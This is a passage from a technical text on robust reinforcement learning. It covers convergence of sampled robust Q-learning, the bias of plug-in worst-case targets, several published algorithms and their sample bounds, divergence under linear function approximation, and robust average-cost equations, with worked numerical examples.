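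These errors do not prevent convergence. For any fixed set of draws, the weighted sum satisfies Blackwell's two conditions, so the averaged update is still a contraction with modulus $\gamma$, but its fixed point differs from that of the intended operator. The errors may partly cancel, but they need not. In a deterministic training environment the first error is zero, so only the error that understates cost remains. A larger $n$ or a more conservative $\eta$ reduces that risk. The first error is harder to correct with stored data, because averaging before sorting requires several next states from the same state and action, and in a continuous environment the learner usually has only one.

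## Temporal-difference learning of robust Q functions

Applying the robust Bellman operator exactly requires the nominal kernel. A learner that does not know the kernel has only observed transitions: in state $s$ it took action $a$, paid cost $c$ and arrived in state $s'$. Temporal-difference learning uses each transition to compute a target $Y$ and moves one table entry part of the way towards it:

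$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(Y - Q(s,a)\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The ordinary target is $Y = c + \gamma V(s')$. For evaluating a fixed policy, $V(s')$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over actions $a'$ drawn from that policy. In Q-learning, which looks for the best policy, $V(s')$ is $\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$.

Most of the robust algorithms with convergence proofs are versions of Q-learning. The constrained problem requires evaluating a fixed policy. The same arguments apply there if the learner averages exactly over the policy's actions, which is easy when the Q function is stored in a table.

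### When sampled updates converge

The standard tool is a theorem that Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh published in 1994. Let $Q^*$ be the fixed point of an operator $\mathcal{T}$, and let $Q_t$ be the table after $t$ updates. With finitely many states and actions, $Q_t$ converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions:

- $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction in the sup-norm.
- The target equals $(\mathcal{T}Q_t)(s,a)$ plus noise whose mean is zero, given everything that happened before.
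- The variance of the noise is at most $C\,(1 + \|Q_t - Q^*\|_\infty^2)$ for some constant $C$.
- At every state-action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

The last condition requires the learner to visit every pair infinitely often, since finitely many step sizes cannot have an infinite sum. A step size of $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit satisfies it. The infinite sum lets an entry move any distance from its starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out.

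The contraction enters through the expected target. Because $Q^*$ is a fixed point and the noise has zero mean,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y] - Q^*(s,a)\,\big| = \big|(\mathcal{T}Q_t)(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}Q^*)(s,a)\big| \le \gamma\,\|Q_t - Q^*\|_\infty .$$

On average, then, every update pulls its entry towards a value that is closer to the truth than the worst entry in the table.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, but Chen and Maguluri (2026) survey bounds that do in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. With a constant step size, the influence of the starting table decays geometrically, but a mean squared error proportional to the step size remains. With step sizes of $\alpha/k$, the mean squared error falls like $1/k$ if $\alpha$ is large enough, but can fall far more slowly if $\alpha$ is too small. For example, suppose there is no noise, every entry has the same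 error, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Steps of $1/k$ then shrink the error roughly like $k^{-0.1}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten billion updates per pair. With steps that behave like $10/k$, each tenfold reduction multiplies the total number of updates by about ten.

Uneven visits slow learning too. Chen and Maguluri show that if the least-visited state-action pair receives a share $d$ of the updates, the average update of ordinary Q-learning is a contraction with modulus $1 - d(1-\gamma)$. Their calculation uses only the sup-norm contraction, so it also holds for a robust operator with an unbiased target. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.01$, the modulus is 0.999. If one pair receives no updates, $d$ is zero and the average update is no longer a contraction.

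The robust operator contracts with the same modulus as the ordinary one, so the first condition still holds, but the zero-mean condition usually fails.

### One sampled next state

The ordinary operator averages $V(s')$ over next states, so it is linear in the nominal row and a single sampled $V(s')$ is an unbiased estimate of the average. A worst-case expectation is generally nonlinear in that row. The obvious estimate of it is the *plug-in* target, which uses the observed next-state frequencies as the nominal row and takes the worst case around them.

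With one observed next state, the dual for a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\varepsilon$ becomes

$$\inf_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda \ln e^{V(s')/\lambda}\Big\} = \inf_{\lambda > 0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon + V(s')\big\} = V(s').$$

This is the ordinary target, as Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*. The radius has no effect, because a Kullback-Leibler ball around a distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome contains only that distribution. The updates still converge, but to the ordinary Q function. In the two-state process, such a learner would estimate a cost of 1.406 from Safe at any radius.

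For costs, the plug-in value always underestimates the worst case on average, which is the unsafe direction. More samples reduce this bias gradually. In the corridor, where Clear costs 1 and Scrape costs 3, the nominal expectation is 1.60 and the exact worst case at radius 0.02 is 1.79. The plug-in value averages 1.60 with one sample, 1.68 with two and 1.74 with four.

The learner understates the cost on average, for the same reason that risk measures estimated from a few samples do. For each $\lambda$, the expression inside the dual's infimum is concave in the nominal row, so the worst case is too. By Jensen's inequality, the plug-in value is therefore at most the exact worst case on average.

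The same bias is milder with total variation. Around a single observed state, the worst distribution in a ball of radius $\sigma$ moves $\sigma$ of probability to the state where $V$ is largest, which gives $(1-\sigma)V(s') + \sigma \max V$. Averaging this over next states gives the contamination value. In the two-state process with radius 0.1, a learner that uses this target converges to a cost of 2.53 from Safe, below the robust cost of 2.8125 for the total-variation ball.

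### Contamination sets

For a contamination set the same target is exactly right, because the worst case is linear in the nominal row. Wang and Zou use

$$Y = c + \gamma\big[(1-R)\,V(s') + R \max_{x} V(x)\big].$$

Suppose the current table has $V = 1$ at Safe and $V = 3$ at Unsafe, with $R = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and the learner observes a move from Safe to Safe at no cost. The robust target is $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3) = 1.08$, and the ordinary target is 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the robust update raises the entry for Safe from 1 to 1.008, while the ordinary update lowers it to 0.99.

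A move to Unsafe would give a robust target of 2.7. The two moves have nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the average target is $0.9 \times 1.08 + 0.1 \times 2.7 = 1.242$. The exact operator uses the worst row (0.81, 0.19) and gives the same value, $0.9 \times 1.38 = 1.242$.

The algorithm learns from one trajectory and stores only the Q table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 numbers, compared with 10 million for a full kernel. Wang and Zou prove convergence with probability 1 for any discount factor below 1, and they also bound the time it takes. Write $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, $\tau$ for the desired accuracy and $\mu_{\min}$ for the long-run share of steps spent at the rarest state-action pair. Up to constants and logarithms, the learner needs

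$$\frac{H^5}{\mu_{\min}\,\tau^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}\,H}{\mu_{\min}}$$

transitions, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the time the trajectory takes to forget its starting point. Wang and Zou compare this with a bound for ordinary Q-learning and find the same rate within a constant factor.

### Batches and multilevel Monte Carlo

Other ambiguity sets need a different way to control the bias. If the learner has a simulator that can draw any number of next states from any chosen pair, it can average over a batch. The remaining bias at $Q^*$ can then cause an error in the learned Q function of up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times its size. In the corridor, four samples leave a bias of 0.05, and a bias of that size in every row could cause an error of up to 0.44 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

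Liu and colleagues remove the bias entirely with multilevel Monte Carlo, a method that adds randomly chosen corrections to a crude estimate. One update at a given pair works as follows:

1. Draw a level $N$, where level $n$ has probability $p_n = h(1-h)^n$.
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in worst case from all of them, and subtract the average of the plug-in worst cases from the odd-numbered half and the even-numbered half. Call the result $\Delta_N$.
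4. Use the target $c + \gamma\,[\,V(s'_1) + \Delta_N/p_N\,]$, where $s'_1$ is the first sampled state.

Dividing by $p_N$ compensates for how rarely each level occurs, so the expected correction is the sum over all levels of the average $\Delta_n$. Each average is the gain from doubling the number of samples from $2^n$ to $2^{n+1}$. In the corridor, the sum begins $1.60 + 0.08 + 0.06$ and approaches 1.79, the exact worst case.

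Dividing by small probabilities can produce very large targets, so the variance condition may fail. Liu and colleagues prove the required bound for $h$ below 0.5 and show that the algorithm converges with probability 1, but they don't give a rate. For such $h$, however, the expected number of samples per update is infinite, because each level uses twice as many samples as the one before and is more than half as likely. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) call the algorithm infeasible for this reason in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*.

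Experiments by Liu and colleagues on an inventory problem with at most ten goods suggest that the restriction on $h$ is stricter than necessary. With $h = 0.49$, the algorithm used about 2.96 million samples on average over five runs. With $h = 0.6$, which is outside the proven range and gives an expected six samples per update, it used about 0.82 million and found the same policy. Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* that a refinement from 2023 needs only a bounded number of samples per update on average and still attains the usual statistical rate.

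Wang and colleagues return to plain batches and control the bias instead of removing it. Their second algorithm adds variance reduction, which Wainwright developed for ordinary Q-learning. At the start of each round, the learner uses a large batch to estimate the operator at a reference table. Within the round, it uses small batches to estimate only the difference between the operator's output at the current table and at the reference table. The two tables are close, so the same samples produce similar errors in both outputs, and most of the noise cancels in the difference.

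Their bounds for Kullback-Leibler sets, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and smallest non-zero nominal probability $p_{\min}$, are of order $SA\,H^5/(\tau^2 p_{\min}^3)$ for plain batches and $SA\,H^4/(\tau^2 p_{\min}^3)$ with variance reduction. At $\gamma = 0.9$, variance reduction lowers the bound by a factor of ten. Both bounds apply when the radius is small enough. The bound for the 2023 multilevel algorithm is of order $SA\,H^5/(\tau^2 p_{\min}^6 \varepsilon^4)$, so halving the radius $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16.

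That growth is hard to justify, since a robust problem with a tiny radius is almost an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues give the first bounds for Kullback-Leibler sets that stay finite as the radius goes to zero. The bounds still depend strongly on $p_{\min}$, with a smallest probability of 0.01 contributing a factor of a million. These are upper bounds, so an algorithm may need far fewer samples.

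### Wasserstein sets

The plug-in target is also biased for Wasserstein balls, but it still gives some protection. In the corridor with an order-1 ball of radius 0.1, the worst case is 1.45 when the ball is centred on Clear alone and 3.7 when it is centred on Scrape alone. Their average under the nominal distribution is 2.125, which is below the exact worst case of 2.3 but above the nominal expectation of 1.6.

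The bias arises because each sampled state gets its own multiplier $\lambda$ in the dual, whereas the exact problem has one $\lambda$ for the whole row. Neufeld and Sester compute this common multiplier from the reference distribution and the current table, and then use a single next state in the target. For costs it is

$$Y = c + \gamma\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^k + \max_y\big[V(y) - \lambda\,d(s',y)^k\big]\Big\}.$$

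With $\lambda$ fixed, the average over $s'$ is linear in the nominal row. In the corridor, $\lambda$ is 7. The bracketed values are 1.7 after Clear and 3.7 after Scrape, and their average under the nominal row is exactly 2.3.

Neufeld and Sester prove that their algorithm converges with probability 1, but they do not prove a rate. The algorithm can learn from a single trajectory, but it also needs the reference distribution to find $\lambda$. It is therefore more useful to a designer who has already estimated the kernel from historical data than to a learner that knows nothing about it.

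### Learning on several time scales

A learner with a single trajectory seldom sees several next states from the same state-action pair in a row, but it can keep running averages and build the nonlinear target from them. The averages must settle faster than the Q table changes, so they use larger step sizes. A 2023 algorithm by Liang and colleagues does this on three time scales. The fastest updates track the expectations in the dual, slower ones adjust the dual variable, and the slowest change the Q table. Wang and Zhang note that Liang and colleagues prove convergence from a single trajectory but do not analyse the rate.

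Wang and Zhang simplify the problem by replacing the Kullback-Leibler worst case with an approximation for small radii. Written for costs, their operator is

$$(\mathcal{R}Q)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\big[\,m(s,a) + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\; v(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and standard deviation of $V(s')$ under the nominal row. This needs no search for a worst row or a dual variable. In the corridor at radius 0.02 it gives 1.78, compared with the exact 1.79.

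The standard deviation is nonlinear in the transition probabilities, but it depends only on the averages of $V(s')$ and $V(s')^2$, and one sample gives an unbiased estimate of each. The algorithm tracks both averages with the larger step sizes and uses them to update the Q table with steps proportional to $1/n$ at iteration $n$. Each iteration draws one next state for every state-action pair, so the method needs a simulator, though it never needs two samples from the same pair at once.

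The operator $\mathcal{R}$ has the same form as the simple chi-square formula with radius $2\varepsilon$, and like that formula it can imply a worst row with negative probabilities. The usual contraction proof therefore fails. Wang and Zhang instead show that changing $V$ by at most $d$ changes the mean and the standard deviation by at most $d$ each. This gives a Lipschitz constant of $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\varepsilon})$, which they assume is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon$ must then be below 0.0062.

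A small change to the proof gives a better constant. The mean and the standard deviation cannot both change by $d$, because the squared mean and the variance of the change in $V$ add up to its mean square, which is at most $d^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|m_1 - m_2| + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,|v_1 - v_2| \le \sqrt{1+2\varepsilon}\; d .$$

The operator is therefore a contraction whenever $\gamma\sqrt{1+2\varepsilon}$ is below 1, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ allows any radius below 0.117. This may partly explain why Wang and Zhang find that the approximation behaves well in an inventory problem even when their assumption does not hold. Their convergence test uses $\gamma = 0.7$ and a radius of 0.1, for which their constant is 1.013 and the sharper constant is 0.767.

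The fixed point of $\mathcal{R}$ differs from the exact robust Q function by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between its largest and smallest entries. In the two-state process with radius 0.005, the approximate cost from Safe is 1.881 and the exact cost is 1.896. The difference is 0.015, and the bound is 0.072. The approximation errs in the unsafe direction here, underestimating the cost, because the high-cost next state is rare. This skews the distribution of costs, and a standard deviation does not capture skew.

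Wang and Zhang prove a central limit theorem for the sampled algorithm, provided every state has a unique best action. As the number of iterations $n$ grows, $\sqrt{n}$ times the error approaches a normal distribution, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many iterations. In the inventory test, the error fell with a fitted exponent of $-0.49$, and the theoretical 95 percent region contained 92.8 percent of 1,000 runs.

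A normal limit could in principle give a confidence interval for a policy's robust cost. But the interval would be centred on the fixed point of $\mathcal{R}$, so a designer would have to add the approximation error before comparing the interval with the budget. Wang and Zhang also leave open how to estimate the covariance while the algorithm runs.

The table compares the methods, with logarithms and constants left out.

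| Method | Ambiguity set | Data needed | Proven result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zou | Contamination | One trajectory | $H^5/(\mu_{\min}\tau^2)$ transitions, plus a mixing term |
| Liu and colleagues | Kullback-Leibler | Simulator | Convergence, no rate |
| Multilevel refinement (2023) | Kullback-Leibler | Simulator | $SA\,H^5/(\tau^2 p_{\min}^6\varepsilon^4)$ samples |
| Wang and colleagues, batches | Kullback-Leibler | Simulator | $SA\,H^5/(\tau^2 p_{\min}^3)$ samples |
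| Wang and colleagues, variance-reduced | Kullback-Leibler | Simulator | $SA\,H^4/(\tau^2 p_{\min}^3)$ samples |
| Neufeld and Sester | Wasserstein | One trajectory and the reference distribution | Convergence, no rate |
| Liang and colleagues | Divergence balls | One trajectory | Convergence, no rate |
| Wang and Zhang | Approximate Kullback-Leibler | Simulator | Error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ iterations |

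### The price of robustness in samples

How much extra data robustness costs depends on the ambiguity set. Shi and colleagues study this for a learner that uses a simulator to estimate the nominal kernel and then applies the robust operator to the estimate. Finding a nearly optimal policy in an ordinary process takes about $SA\,H^3/\tau^2$ samples. For a total-variation ball of radius $\sigma$, they prove that the requirement is

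$$\frac{SA\,H^2}{\tau^2}\,\min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big\},$$

and that no method can do better, up to logarithms. The robust problem is never harder than the ordinary one by this measure. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a radius of 0.1 requires about as many samples as ordinary learning, and a radius of 0.5 requires about a fifth as many.

A large total-variation radius brings the robust values of different states closer together, which makes sampling errors less harmful and helps explain the saving. From any state, the adversary can send the process to the worst state with probability $\sigma$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robust values of two states can therefore differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this bound is about 1.8, compared with 10 for an ordinary process.

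Chi-square sets can require many more samples. Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of $SA\,(1+\sigma)H^4/\tau^2$. At a radius of about 1, they also prove a matching lower bound, which is $H$ times the ordinary requirement. For very large radii, the requirement keeps growing with $\sigma$.

Chi-square sets can need more data because their worst case can depend heavily on rare events. At radius 1, the worst case can raise the probability of a next state from 0.0001 to about 0.0101, a hundredfold increase. A batch of 1,000 samples misses that state about 90 percent of the time, and the estimated worst case then gives it zero probability.

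Recent work has mostly extended these results. Li, Wang and Si (2025) give near-optimal bounds for divergence sets in which the adversary chooses independently across states but not across actions. Wang and Zhang (2026) reach the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate for the approximate operator with one sample per pair at each iteration, whereas an earlier one-sample method with a simulator had a slower rate. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question, even for ordinary reinforcement learning, whether methods that do not estimate the kernel can match the best sample requirements in every regime and still save memory.

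### States that training never reaches

The convergence theorem requires visits to every state-action pair, which happen in the nominal environment. The robust Q function describes a different environment, where the process may spend much more time in dangerous states. Wang and Zou call this an "off-transition-kernel" setting, by analogy with off-policy learning, which uses data from one policy to learn about another.

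Suppose the two-state process has a third state, Wreck, which costs 1 per step and is never left, so its cost value is 10. The nominal kernel never leads from Safe or Unsafe to Wreck, but the worst-case kernel in a contamination set with $R = 0.1$ does, and the robust cost from Safe is 5.37. If the learner starts with a table of zeros and trains on nominal trajectories from Safe, it never visits Wreck, and that entry stays at zero. Unsafe then has the highest cost value in the table, and the learner's estimate for Safe converges to 2.53. With a budget of 3, the policy would be accepted even though its robust cost is well over the limit.

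This does not contradict Wang and Zou's theorem, because their conditions exclude states that the trajectory never visits. The finite-time bound grows without limit as $\mu_{\min}$ goes to zero. Shi and colleagues obtain a similar dependence for learning from a fixed dataset, where the inverse of the smallest coverage probability replaces the number of state-action pairs.

Starting every entry at the highest possible cost, here 10, avoids the underestimate and gives the correct 5.37. However, every unvisited state then keeps that highest cost, even if it is safe. If the third state were a harmless storeroom that training never entered, the correct robust cost would be 2.53, but the learner would still compute 5.37.

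Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets exclude next states with zero nominal probability, so Wreck would not affect the cost from Safe. The worst case can still give rare states more weight. At a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.02, it can raise a probability of 0.001 to about 0.012, so the robust cost may depend heavily on a state that appears in very little of the data.

The problem is worse in safe reinforcement learning because a careful training policy avoids the states whose costs matter most for robust learning. A simulator that can start in any state solves this for simulated training if it models those states accurately. On a physical robot, visiting every state-action pair often would cause frequent crashes, so the designer has to supply the missing costs from outside knowledge or accept a conservative upper bound.

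## Function approximation and long-run average cost

The convergence results for tabular learning require a table with one entry per state-action pair and a discount factor below 1. A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table. Some safety limits, such as collisions per hour, are averages over an indefinitely long run, without discounting later costs. In both cases, the sup-norm contraction alone is not enough to prove convergence.

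### Fitting after each update

Linear function approximation describes each state by a few numbers called features and writes the cost value as a weighted sum of them. Applying the Bellman operator usually gives a table that no choice of weights can express, so the learner replaces it with the closest one it can express. The usual measure of closeness is least squares, with each state weighted by its share $d(s)$ of the training data:

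$$\|x\|_d = \Big(\sum_s d(s)\,x(s)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

This replacement is a projection $\Pi$, and the full update is the projected operator $\Pi\mathcal{T}$. Projection never expands the weighted distance, and neither does averaging under the kernel that produced the data. The averaging claim holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and $d$ is that kernel's long-run distribution. The ordinary projected operator for a fixed policy is therefore a contraction with modulus $\gamma$ in the weighted distance, provided the data come from that policy.

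The robust operator averages under a worst-case kernel, but the data come from a different one. In the two-state process, if Safe has feature 1 and Unsafe has feature 2, a single weight $w$ produces the table $(w, 2w)$. The nominal process spends 5/6 of its time in Safe and 1/6 in Unsafe. With a total-variation radius of 0.25, the worst-case probability that the next state is Unsafe is 0.35 from Safe and 0.75 from Unsafe. The figures below show how one update at $\gamma = 0.9$ changes the difference between the tables for $w = 0$ and $w = 1$.

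| Stage | Difference | Sup-norm distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (1, 2) | 2 | 1.225 |
| After the robust operator | (1.215, 1.575) | 1.575 | 1.282 |
| After the fit | (1.025, 2.05) | 2.05 | 1.255 |

The operator shrinks the sup-norm distance but expands the weighted distance, while the fit expands the sup-norm distance and shrinks the weighted one. Applying both makes each distance 2.5 percent larger.

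For any $w \ge 0$, the update is $w \leftarrow 1.025\,w + 0.222$. After 50 rounds from zero, the estimated cost from Safe is 21.7, although the exact robust cost is 4.92 and no cost can exceed 10. The update also raises negative weights, so the projected equation has no solution. With the same features and data, the nominal operator multiplies the error by 0.85 and converges. The robust iteration converges for radii below 0.214.

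### A condition that restores contraction

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which the projected robust operator for a fixed policy does contract. (The published version is *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation* (Tamar, Mannor and Xu, 2014).) Let $\hat p$ be the kernel that generated the data. For some $\beta < 1$, every kernel $q$ in the ambiguity set must satisfy

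$$\gamma\, q(s' \mid s) \le \beta\, \hat p(s' \mid s) \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

As in the sup-norm proof, the robust operator's outputs for $V_1$ and $V_2$ differ at each state by at most $\gamma$ times the average of $|V_1 - V_2|$ under some row in the set. The condition bounds this by $\beta$ times the average under $\hat p$. Averaging under $\hat p$ does not expand the weighted distance, so the robust operator is a contraction with modulus $\beta$ in that distance, and it remains one after projection. The error of the projected operator's fixed point is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times the error of the best possible fit.

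At $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case probability of each next state must be less than 11.1 percent above its probability in the data. In the two-state process, the worst-case chance of going from Safe to Unsafe must stay below 0.111, so the total-variation radius must be below 0.011, about a twentieth of the radius at which the example starts to diverge. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted increase is about 1 percent.

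The condition also rules out any worst-case transition that has zero probability under the data kernel, so a contamination set that adds Crash to the corridor violates it at every radius. Kullback-Leibler and chi-square sets can violate it by making rare next states much more likely. For a given $\beta$, the largest set that satisfies the condition corresponds to conditional value-at-risk over the worst fraction $\gamma/\beta$ of next states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it ignores less than the best tenth of outcomes, so it is only slightly more cautious than the mean.

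A designer who controls the simulator can relax the limit by changing $\hat p$. If the simulator moves from Safe to Unsafe with probability 0.14 instead of 0.1, while the ambiguity set stays centred on the nominal kernel, the permitted radius rises from 0.011 to 0.056.

Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is restrictive and know of no way to relax it for general features. It does not apply to transitions into terminal states, whose values are known and cancel in the proof. If a crash ends the run at a fixed cost, the worst case can therefore make crashes much more likely without breaking the contraction. But they show that the iteration can diverge if the condition fails at a single non-terminal state, even when the learner uses that state's exact value instead of an approximation.

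Another way to secure convergence is to fit with an averager, which sets each fitted value to a weighted average of the target values, as nearest-neighbour methods do. Averaging cannot increase sup-norm distances, so the fitted robust operator keeps the modulus $\gamma$ for any ambiguity set. However, coarse averaging can remove the robustness. If Safe and Unsafe share a single value in the two-state process, every transition distribution gives the same expected next-state value, so the estimate converges to 1.67 at every radius.

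### Frozen targets for chi-square sets

*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) proves an error bound without requiring the projected operator to contract. Its algorithm learns the optimal robust Q-function from one trajectory, for any discount factor below 1.

They first remove the bias of the sampled target. Their dual for a chi-square ball of radius $\delta$, rewritten for costs, is

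$$\sup_q\; q\cdot V = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \sqrt{1+\delta}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\max(V(s')-\eta,\,0)^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

One observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation, but not of its square root. For any $z > 0$, however, $\sqrt{z}$ is the smallest value of $z/(2u) + u/2$ over positive $u$. Substituting this moves everything random inside a plain expectation:

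$$\sup_q\; q\cdot V = \inf_{\eta,\;u>0}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\Big[\eta + \frac{\sqrt{1+\delta}}{2}\Big(\frac{\max(V(s')-\eta,\,0)^2}{u}+u\Big)\Big].$$

In the corridor with radius 0.04, the best values are $\eta = -2.98$ and $u = 4.67$. The bracket is then 1.13 after Clear and 3.31 after Scrape, and its average under the nominal row is 1.78, the exact worst case. Other values of $\eta$ and $u$ can overstate this cost but never understate it, so any error is in the safe direction.

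The best $\eta$ and $u$ vary between state-action pairs, so the learner fits both with their own features. Dividing by $u$ could make the gradients very large, so the algorithm keeps $u$ above a small floor $\ell$. With this floor, the algorithm overstates the worst-case expectation by at most $\sqrt{1+\delta}\,\ell/2$.

The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Freeze the current Q function, after clipping it to the range of possible values.
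2. Use the next $N$ transitions to fit $\eta$ and $u$ for the frozen Q function.
3. Use the next $K$ transitions to calculate targets and fit a new Q function to them.
4. Replace the frozen Q function with the new one.

Freezing lets the proof compare each new Q function with the exact operator's output. If $Q_k$ is the frozen function in round $k$, then

$$\|Q_{k+1}-Q^*\|_\infty \le \|Q_{k+1}-\mathcal{T}Q_k\|_\infty + \gamma\,\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty .$$

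The exact operator contracts in the sup-norm, so the errors of all the rounds add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest one. With $b = \sqrt{1+\delta}$, the expected error after $k$ rounds is at most

$$\gamma^k\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[e_K + E_Q + \frac{\gamma}{\mu}\Big(e_N + E_\eta + \frac{b}{2}\Big(E_u+\frac{E_u^2}{\ell}\Big)+\frac{b\,\ell}{2}\Big)\Big].$$

The sampling errors $e_K$ and $e_N$ go to zero as $K$ and $N$ grow. $E_\eta$ and $E_u$ measure how poorly the features represent the best $\eta$ and $u$. $E_Q$ is the largest sup-norm error from fitting one exact robust update, over all Q functions the algorithm could produce. The number $\mu$ measures how well the data distinguish the Q features from one another. For a table, $\mu$ is at most the share of visits to the rarest state-action pair. If that pair gets 1 percent of the visits, the terms in the inner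 bracket are multiplied by at least 90 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Even features that can represent $Q^*$ exactly may have a large $E_Q$, because they must also fit the intermediate updates. In the two-state process, with exact total-variation targets at radius 0.25 and values clipped to between 0 and 10, the iteration no longer diverges. It converges to 5.56 for Safe and 10 for Unsafe, but the exact robust costs are 4.92 and 6.48. $E_Q$ is 1.78, so the bound allows an error of 17.8, which is useless because costs cannot exceed 10.

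If the features are accurate enough, about $\epsilon^{-6}$ transitions suffice for an error of $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithms. Under this bound, halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times for the usual tabular rate. A smaller error also requires a lower floor $\ell$, which makes the gradients noisier. Mandal and colleagues also prove that choosing the best action under the learned Q function loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the error in that function, a factor of 20 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

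### Target networks

Deep Q-learning uses a similar method. It calculates targets with a second copy of its neural network, called the target network, which either stays fixed for many training steps or slowly follows the main network. If the target network stays fixed, training between replacements is an ordinary regression problem, and the inequality above applies from one replacement to the next. If every fit is within 0.05 of the exact robust update at every state and action, the accumulated error at $\gamma = 0.9$ is at most 0.5.

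The inequality also holds for a neural network, but it is hard to show that the fitting error is small. Mandal and colleagues bound their sampling errors using linear features, concave objectives and a fixed behaviour policy. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, and the policy that collects the data usually changes during training. Mandal and colleagues also test a neural version on a pendulum task, but they say their theory does not cover this experiment.

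A network can have a low training loss and still have a large sup-norm error. Suppose a dangerous state makes up one in 10,000 training samples and the network's error there is 1. That state adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, but the sup-norm error is at least 1, and the bound then allows an accumulated error of 10. Target networks can make training more stable, but they do not restore the contraction guarantee that holds for a tabular value function.

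### Average cost without a discount

The long-run average cost of a policy is the limit of its expected total cost over $n$ steps, divided by $n$. In the two-state process, it is 1/6 under the nominal kernel. With a total-variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case probability of being Unsafe at the next step is 0.2 from Safe and 0.6 from Unsafe, which doubles the average cost to 1/3. The policy would therefore meet a budget of 0.25 per step under the nominal kernel but exceed it in the worst case.

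For a fixed policy, write $c(s)$ and $\mathcal{U}_s$ for the cost and the ambiguity set at the action it takes in $s$. The robust Bellman equation for the average cost is

$$g + h(s) = c(s) + \sup_{q\in\mathcal{U}_s} q\cdot h .$$

Here $g$ is the worst-case average cost, and the relative value $h(s)$ is how much more it costs in total to start in $s$ than in a reference state where $h$ is set to 0. Yue Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that a solution $(g, h)$ has this meaning for compact rectangular uncertainty sets, whether the adversary keeps one kernel or changes it at every step. In the example, setting $h(\text{Safe}) = 0$ gives $h(\text{Unsafe}) = 1.667$ and $g = 0.333$.

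Adding a constant $k$ to $h$ adds $k$ to both sides, so the equation has infinitely many solutions. The operator on the right-hand side therefore cannot be a contraction in any norm, although it never increases distances in the sup-norm. Since the constant does not affect the policy, the remedy is to treat tables that differ by a constant as the same.

This requires a *semi-norm*, which is like a norm except that a nonzero table can have size zero. The simplest choice here is the span, the largest entry minus the smallest, which is zero exactly when all entries are equal. Applied repeatedly to a table of zeros, the operator in the example gives (0, 1), (0.2, 1.6) and (0.48, 2.04). The entries keep growing, but their spans, 1, 1.4 and 1.56, approach 1.667. The next application raises the entries by 0.312 and 0.376, and the average cost of 0.333 lies between these increases.

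The span shrinks in one step if the next-state distributions from every two states overlap. Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in an early version of *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, claim that it is enough for every kernel in a compact set to be irreducible (every state can reach every other) and aperiodic (returns to a state do not follow a fixed cycle). A counterexample is a robot that always goes from Dock to Corridor and from Corridor to Work, and at Work either stays or returns to Dock with equal probability. This process is irreducible and aperiodic, but Dock and Work have no possible next state in common. A difference of (0, 1, 0) between two tables becomes (1, 0, 0) after one step, which has the same span, and (0, 0, 0.5) after two.

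### A semi-norm in which the operator contracts

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a semi-norm that takes later steps into account. In the Dock example, with $\alpha = 0.9$, the size of a difference is the largest of its span now, its span after one step divided by 0.9, its span after two steps divided by $0.9^2$, and so on. The three differences then have sizes 1.111, 1 and 0.556. Every step multiplies the size by at most 0.9, because each later span is then one step closer and is divided by 0.9 one time fewer.

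The robust version must allow the kernel and the policy to change at every step. For each allowed kernel and deterministic policy, Xu and colleagues take the matrix of transition probabilities between states and subtract the long-run distribution from every row. The result is a fluctuation matrix $F$, which sends every constant table to zero. They then define

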